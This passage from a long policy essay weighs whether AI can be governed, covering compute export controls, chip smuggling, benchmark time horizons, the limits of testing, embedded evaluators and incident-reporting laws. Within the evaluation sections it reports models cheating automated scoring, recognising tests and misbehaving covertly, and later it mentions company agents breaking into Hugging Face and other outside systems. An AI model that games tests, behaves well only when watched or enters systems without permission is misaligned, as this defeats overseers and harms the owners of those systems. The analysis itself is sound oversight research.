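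The controls were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the Constitution protects computer code as speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the controls and let companies sell strong encryption to most of the world after a single technical review.

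The controls weren't a complete failure if the aim was delay. Vermeer thinks they very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But anyone motivated enough could still get it, and the NSA probably worried about those people most. American software companies also seem to have lost sales to foreign competitors that had no such limits.

The controls also made Americans less safe. Developers built the weak "export-grade" option into internet standards and often left it there. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules changed, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it. Of the four cases here, I think this is the clearest example of a safety rule creating the kind of danger it was meant to prevent.

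### What made control easier

The four cases suggest seven conditions that help a government control a technology:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Airliners | Encryption in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties able to do it | Yes, some dozens of states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scarce and visible input | Yes | Partly | No, but an airliner is hard to hide | No |
| Cheap detection of violations | At declared sites | Yes, though slow | Yes, after a crash | No |
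| Acceptable substitute | Partly, such as an ally's protection | Yes | Yes, a safer design | No |
| Someone solvent to hold liable | No | Partly | Yes | Companies, but not individuals |
| Cooperation between states | Mostly, since 1968 | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Some failures are tolerable | So far | Yes | Yes | No, one leaked copy is enough |

Comparing periods within a single case is more informative than comparing cases, because the technology stays roughly the same. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, although uranium was no easier to enrich then than in 1968, when the NPT was signed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union saw the plan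 as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. The scarcity of enriched uranium was therefore not enough to make international control work without cooperation between the most powerful states.

The American government controlled encryption fairly easily while hardly anyone else had a use for it, but lost control when banks, shops and millions of computer owners began using it. The mathematics was never scarce, so the growing number of users seems to explain much of this change.

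Regulators also need to both detect violations and punish them. Inspectors could visit Iraq's declared sites without learning about the undeclared ones, while air samples exposed a violation that official reports had concealed. Detecting North Korea's violations didn't stop its programme. Boeing, by contrast, stood to lose customers and pay billions of dollars, and regulators could ground its aircraft until it fixed them.

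All three of the relative successes included serious failures. North Korea built nuclear weapons, factories made CFCs illegally for years, and 346 people died in 737 MAX crashes. Governments had time to respond because none of these failures was final. If regulation must prevent every such failure to count as a success, all four cases are failures.

### Choosing the examples afterwards

People who argue from past cases know how those cases ended before choosing them. A supporter of regulation can pick the ozone layer and a sceptic can pick PGP, but neither choice shows how often regulation works. Researchers have the same problem. Vermeer chose his cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and Hatz looked only for works that used nuclear history.

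The list of conditions is also open to doubt. Seven conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Many other lists would fit the same history equally well. Testing the list on a case that wasn't used to create it would be more convincing.

Editing the genes of human embryos is one such case. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that tens of thousands of people could do this work single-handedly, yet a strong taboo among scientists keeps it rare. Going by the list, having so many capable people should make control difficult. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for three years, but there was no rush to copy him.

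This may be partly because the work needs patients and clinics, which are already strictly regulated, and partly because a scientist who breaks the taboo has little to gain and could lose their career. The second reason suggests adding to the list the condition that breaking the rule shouldn't bring much reward, which is consistent with Becker's inequality.

Another remedy is to examine as many cases as possible instead of the famous ones. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review of 224 studies of treaties' effects. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly had no measurable effect, and a few may have done harm. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that seemed likely to help.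 Provisions for oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants a new treaty, though it doesn't mean the next one will fail. Some treaties in the review had too little good research behind them to show an effect either way, and an average over human rights and fishing agreements may be a poor guide to a treaty on uranium or CFCs. Supporters still have to explain why their proposal would be one of the exceptions. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions fit the finding about enforcement. The NPT fits it less well because its enforcement comes from outside the treaty.

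The nuclear example is also subject to survivorship bias. Bourgon, who thinks the history is encouraging, also says "we got lucky along the way". If a false alarm had started a nuclear war during the Cold War, few people would have survived to judge whether arms control worked. Eight decades without a nuclear war are good evidence that one wasn't inevitable, but they don't show how close one came.

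## Computing power as a point of control for AI

People who think AI law can work hope that governments can track chips much as inspectors track enriched uranium and plutonium. Training a frontier model takes a large building full of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, whereas a spammer needs only a list of addresses and some hijacked computers.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can withhold chips, and officials can count them and measure what they do. A few companies also dominate several steps of chip production.

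ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's advanced chips, and Nvidia, in California, designs the ones most AI developers buy. Google designs competing AI chips, called TPUs, but TSMC makes those too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 matched the computing power of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. ASML's machines are a far better chokepoint than the spammers' banks, which a seller could replace within weeks.

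### What a large training run needs

California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, so a run of that size takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 chips, the 29,000 would cost about $900 million. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling can roughly double that, for a total of about 40 megawatts. That is enough to supply more than 30,000 American homes, though the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts.

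A developer could try to hide a training run by using fewer chips for longer, but a thousand chips would need almost eight years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Dividing the full number of chips among 29 ordinary buildings would be harder to detect, since each building would draw only about 1.4 megawatts. But the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data throughout the run, which is much slower between buildings than within one. Better methods of training across distant sites would therefore weaken this kind of control.

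### Thresholds and customer checks

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding that threshold or of learning that it will. In the example above, a training run of that size would need 2,900 chips.

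These thresholds are useful because a developer has to reserve chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much computation a run will use before it knows what the model will be able to do. But the developer does the counting itself. A cloud company that rents out the chips could provide a second record, much as banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. It knows how many chips a customer uses and who pays for them, even if it can't see what the customer is computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme like this to enforce its existing policies and to find out how people get around them.

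In November 2026 the US government adopted a version of this for foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. (The text speaks of "Super Intelligence" throughout, because an executive order had renamed AI, but it covers quite ordinary AI.)

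The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so a data centre can supply such companies with the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s before the rule applies. A customer that stayed just below the limit would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

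That is a strict limit for one data centre or several linked ones. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of a dozen unconnected suppliers. It would struggle to train a single large model that way but could run many copies of an existing one. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media, so somebody has to check that chips rented for recommendations aren't used for anything else.

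### Four years of export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules cover foreign products that depend on American technology, so they apply to chips made in Taiwan. Nvidia responded to the first limits by designing chips that fell just below them, and the government tightened the rules a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought many of the weaker chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, in about two months.

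The policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences worldwide, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In December President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A rule issued the following month let officials consider applications case by case. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that this rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

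Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* describes licensing records that a congressional committee released in November 2026. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and the US government approved 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although both were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. Few seem to have arrived. None had been delivered by May. In July a Commerce Department official said there had been very few shipments, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

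The November rule tightened the controls again by adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. It exempted companies based in the United States if they met reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also removed an export control on AI model weights, part of the worldwide rule that nobody had enforced.

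### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and enough chips for more than 20 simultaneous training runs like the one in the example. The low end comes from indictments and journalists' investigations. The high end allows for undetected smuggling and would mean that smugglers had supplied most of China's AI computing power.

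Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though sellers of contraband may well exaggerate, and CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

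The alleged smuggling methods are fairly simple. In September 2026 federal prosecutors charged the owner of a California computer company with sending more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment says he told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no licence at the time, and then used freight companies to send the servers on to China. One order was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million.

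Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes a larger case, in which about $2.5 billion of servers were recorded as going to a company in Bangkok but allegedly went to China. The accused are said to have peeled off the servers' labels with a hair dryer and stuck them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers. US officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space the servers would have needed.

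Their figure is plausible. At the price in the California case, and with the usual eight chips to a server, $2.5 billion buys about 71,000 chips, which need about 100 megawatts. Thailand's AI data centres total only a few hundred megawatts. Nvidia replied that a start-up can use its servers as security to raise money for a building, so buying them first isn't suspicious. But comparing sales with electricity supplies can at least identify orders worth investigating, and no comparable check was possible with spam.

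Judging the controls means comparing the chips China got with the number it would have bought legally without them. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted markets had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. By August 2026 its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The 660,000 smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China had about 9 percent of the world's computing power, including smuggled chips.

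So the controls have probably deprived China of a lot of computing power, though part of the gap must be due to the huge sums American companies have spent on data centres. Chinese companies make some chips themselves and rent others abroad. The renting is displacement of the kind that Hui and colleagues found with cyberattacks, and the November rule is meant to stop it.

An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the 879,000 chips approved in six months had more computing power than smugglers had moved in over three years, by Epoch's median estimate. A government can therefore weaken its own controls more by approving sales than smugglers do by evading them.

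### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to verify where their advanced chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists three methods: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and a signal that each chip sends when it connects to a network.

The third method is hard to cheat because no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip replies to a trusted server in Singapore within five thousandths of a second, it can be no more than 750 kilometres away, so it isn't in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be slow, but repeated slow replies, or none at all, would give an inspector a reason to visit.

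The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require non-American companies that rent out AI chips to use its location software. The software then covered just over 100,000 chips, probably less than 1 percent of the world's stock.

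The share of AI computing power in old chips without the feature would shrink quickly. Epoch found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continues, the chips sold in any nine months add about as much computing power as all the chips sold before them. A requirement that covered every new chip would therefore reach about half the world's AI computing power within nine months and three-quarters within 18.

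The bill would only reveal where a chip is and would not let anyone switch off a stolen chip. In 2027, Foster plans to propose a stricter system that would require each advanced chip to check that it has a licence before connecting.

Another bill, the Match Act, would press American allies to stop selling and maintaining advanced chipmaking equipment for China. Such a machine is the size of a bus and needs regular attention from its maker's engineers, so it is much harder to smuggle than a crate of servers. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had included both bills in its version of the annual defence bill. Neither was law on 3 December 2026. That day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group, who put the chance of at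 least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65 percent.

### How fast the control wears away

All these controls assume that a powerful model needs a large amount of computation. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r every year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of k is

t = log k ÷ log r.

Scher and colleagues' estimate that the requirement falls by two-thirds a year makes r equal to 3. The table also shows a rate twice as fast, for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today:

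| Yearly improvement | Until 10^25 operations are enough | Until 760 H100s can do it in 100 days | Until one H100 can do it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 3.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 6 times | 15 months | 2.0 years | 5.7 years |

After two to three years, then, a customer could train today's frontier model on rented chips without reaching the limit in the November rule. Yampolskiy's worry about training on a desktop computer would come true in six to nine years, or sooner if desktop computers become as powerful as an H100. These estimates assume steady progress, and a breakthrough could make both happen earlier.

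As this happens, a fixed threshold misses more and more models that can do what once required a frontier model. It also catches more companies as budgets grow, including some well behind the leaders. Legislators can lower the threshold to keep up with a particular dangerous ability, but then they have to regulate universities and eventually hobbyists. Or they can raise it to cover only the largest training runs at the time, which leaves older abilities unregulated.

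Thresholds also don't cover computation after training. Recent models can spend a long time reasoning before they answer. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment it writes needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per fragment. One H100 running at its training speed would take about half a second to produce 1,000 fragments and about 50 seconds to produce 100,000. The longer reasoning may produce a much better answer without adding to the regulated total.

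Anyone who wants to use a model on a large scale still needs many chips. If generating text is a tenth as efficient as training and each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the 29,000 chips in the example could run more than 100,000 copies at once, while a single server with eight chips could run about 30. Control over chips could therefore limit an attack on thousands of companies at once, but it wouldn't stop one person from asking one copy how to make a pathogen.

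People who use open-weight models don't have to train their own. DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips to train V3, but anyone who downloads the model can run it on a server with eight H200s. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind the United States.

Those lags are shorter than efficiency gains alone would explain for a follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, which would trail by 15 to 25 months. To keep the lag to six months through efficiency alone, a follower would need roughly 40 to 60 percent of the computing power the leaders use. Followers with much less are presumably saving effort in other ways, for example by reading published research or training on the answers of leading models, and chip controls do little to prevent either.

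### What the leaders keep

Greater efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets everyone do more with the chips they have. A company with a very large budget therefore tends to develop new abilities first, and to have more advanced ones by the time a smaller company catches up.

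In the example, a company limited to 10^25 operations reaches today's frontier after about two years at the threefold rate. By then, a company still using 10^26 operations, ten times as many, can train a model that would take 10^27 today.

While only a few companies have a dangerous AI ability, regulators could require them to test for it and keep the model weights secret. A company with a tenth of the computing power could train its own version 15 to 25 months later. Until then, software makers could use the leading model to find and repair the flaws that later attackers would look for. But if the nearest rivals are only six months behind, software makers would lose most of that time unless the controls covered those rivals too.

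Controls on chips might determine who could build an uncontrollable superintelligence first and when, but defenders couldn't use that superintelligence to prepare for the next one. The controls would have to hold for as long as the danger lasted, even as the computing power needed to build a superintelligence kept falling. That is the reason for the proposal to ban research on better algorithms as well. *Why a research ban?* admits that no law can stop scientists from thinking about such algorithms in private, and that some might share their results through an underground network. It expects that investigators could break up these networks and that research would slow down immensely. But investigators would have little of the physical evidence that makes chips easy to regulate, because an algorithm, like the encryption code of the 1990s, fits in a printed book.

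## Whether regulators can keep up with AI and see inside it

The pacing problem arises when a technology changes faster than the law on it. Rules can fall behind, as a fixed compute threshold does when training gets cheaper. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty that scholars call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

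The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to regulate a technology both before anyone knows how it will develop and after its makers have become powerful. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some during the negotiations, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. By that autumn, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations, and companies of that size have the money to resist regulation. Governments have still managed to regulate an established industry before. They phased out CFCs after decades of use, though it helped that the manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

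### Measuring the gap

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

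GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a task-completion time horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, which is at least 274 times as long. The horizon therefore doubled about every 4.4 months, all between the Commission's proposal and the start of its powers over such models. At that rate, the horizon grows more than sixfold while a bill takes a year to pass and come into force.

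METR changed its method between the two figures. In March 2026, it corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less (METR 2026). Even if either figure were off by that much, the increase would still be more than 200-fold. A bigger problem is that METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models, and it considers any result above 16 hours unreliable.

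The horizon is also a poor guide to messy work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. If the benchmarks overstated the horizon by a constant factor of 30 (an invented figure), AI would reach any given level on real work only about five doublings, or less than two years, later than the benchmarks imply. But Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would mean that AI is also improving more slowly on real work.

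METR's own later results partly support him. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still improving exponentially on some tasks that a computer can mark.

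How quickly AI progress makes a law outdated depends on what the law covers. A duty to report serious incidents within 15 days works about as well for a model with a 16-hour time horizon as for GPT-4. A list of dangerous abilities, or a test that a model must pass, can be out of date before the first inspection.

### What a test can show

To apply a rule to a model, a regulator has to find out what the model can do. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by passing the automatic scoring without doing the task properly. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. If horizons double every 4.4 months, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. Neither way of scoring is obviously right, because a model that cheated may or may not have been able to do the task honestly. Lawyers could therefore dispute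 whether a law covering every model with a horizon above 40 hours applied to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models can also recognise tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The share of tests in which this happened rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one training run. The same project found a training method that cut covert misbehaviour by a factor of up to 30. However, AI News' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports the researchers' warning that a model's awareness of its situation can distort such results.

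Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of its tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 8 percent of all tests, which is close to the real rate. If it recognises 95 percent, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.5 percent and may approve the model. Testing can therefore still be useful at a recognition rate of 20.6 percent, but the trend is worrying. A model might also recognise a test without writing that down.

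Even an honest test result may not mean much outside the setting in which testers obtained it. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure it does. OpenAI points out that a model's performance also depends on the software around it, which controls its tools and how it recovers from mistakes. A customer who gives the model better tools than the testers did may get a more capable system than the one the testers examined.

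Short deadlines and restricted access also limit what testers can do. For its test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had remote access for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR said it hadn't set out to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around all of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A legislature could solve these problems by giving testers more time and forbidding release until they finish, but it couldn't stop a model from recognising a test.

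### Complying on paper

Under California's SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework and chooses the thresholds in it. If a threshold is vague, the developer can reach it without having to admit that it has.

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where the company's AI helps it make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

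More data didn't settle whether Anthropic had passed the threshold of a twofold speed-up. METR then estimated that scores for the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. The best estimate is therefore 1.9 if the threshold applies to all progress, and about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 if it applies only to the part due to AI. Both figures are below two, but at the top of the range the company would be past the threshold on either reading.

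A company can honestly choose the reading that suits it, and a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove the choice wrong. A published argument also doesn't have to be good. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence about the overall risk.

### Laws that adjust themselves

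In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislators to pass rules now that take effect only if something measurable happens. He suggests three designs: a trigger that starts a rule at a set point, a sliding scale that tightens it gradually, and a decision tree that prepares different rules for different futures. For example, if AI destroys jobs, unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich could rise automatically. If models reach a certain score on a benchmark, the law could bar developers from training them on material about human weaknesses such as herd behaviour.

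This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would vote before the industry was too powerful to regulate, but restrictions would start only if needed. Companies would also know the rules in advance. Several developers have already made similar promises voluntarily. Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough.

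An automatic law needs a number that the regulated companies can't easily influence. Unemployment figures qualify because government statisticians collect them. AI benchmarks mostly don't, because results depend on the setup and the scoring, and the tasks soon become too easy for new models. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, then expanded its set of tasks ten months later and again ten months after that. A statute tied to the original tasks would already be out of date. A decision tree also covers only the situations that someone anticipated, and when the European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, it didn't anticipate ChatGPT.

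Legislators can let an agency update the thresholds in a law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European method is faster, but it gives companies a smaller group of people to lobby.

Another remedy is to require an outcome, as Tegmark proposed, and let the developer choose the method. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when training methods change, but somebody still has to check before a disaster whether the developer has met it.

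Volkswagen showed how that check can fail. American law limited the pollution from its diesel cars but didn't specify how engineers should meet the limits. The company installed software that recognised the official laboratory test and cut emissions while it lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor models in real use, which would help against a model that behaves well only in tests, provided people could survive its first serious failure outside them.

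### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and watch how it builds its models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

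The talks over terms were difficult. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

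Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the much better terms that Anthropic then agreed with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The details come mainly from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

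| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people with desks and company equipment | Short projects, such as six people from Apollo for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Apollo may talk freely only to pre-approved employees |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Selected models and records, but not the staff messaging system |
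| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Left out | Customer data, legal advice, usually model architecture | Whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments |

Anthropic came fairly close to its pledge, while OpenAI fell well short. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said the arrangements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement the leading companies signed in September. That last claim may well be true, since the accord calls for an independent evaluator without specifying how the evaluator should work. Altman's promise was more specific, so outsiders could see that OpenAI hadn't kept it.

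In October OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

Access of this kind does produce information. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed after working with its internal data and staff for 11 weeks, in a project that began before the September pledge. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces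 a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions and arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public and from rivals, but not from a government inspector who is bound to secrecy.

Evaluators who depend on a developer's invitation also have a reason to temper their criticism. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. According to Reuters, they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators influenced how they wrote and redacted their report.

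Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the present arrangement as far less independent than bank examination. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. A law could give AI evaluators the same independence and authority. That wouldn't guarantee that they would notice a danger or act on it, since American regulators had examiners inside the biggest banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

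## What AI laws required and did during the incidents of 2026

Several AI laws already gave governments some authority over developers by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Other cases soon emerged of companies' agents entering outside systems without permission. If the laws did not change the companies' behaviour at all, critics can fairly call them regulatory theatre.

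### Duties and penalties

Under the EU AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must test those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

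| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
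| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ a great deal. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 18 hours' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the least that counts as large in the state. If reporting an incident would delay a product by a few days, such a company might save money by hiding the incident and risking the fine. A fine of 3 percent of turnover equals about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. The California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to the bill.

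The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 sets no penalties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It could still have some indirect legal effect, because a company that publicly promises to be careful and then isn't may be liable for deceiving its customers.

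### Who had to report the Hugging Face breach

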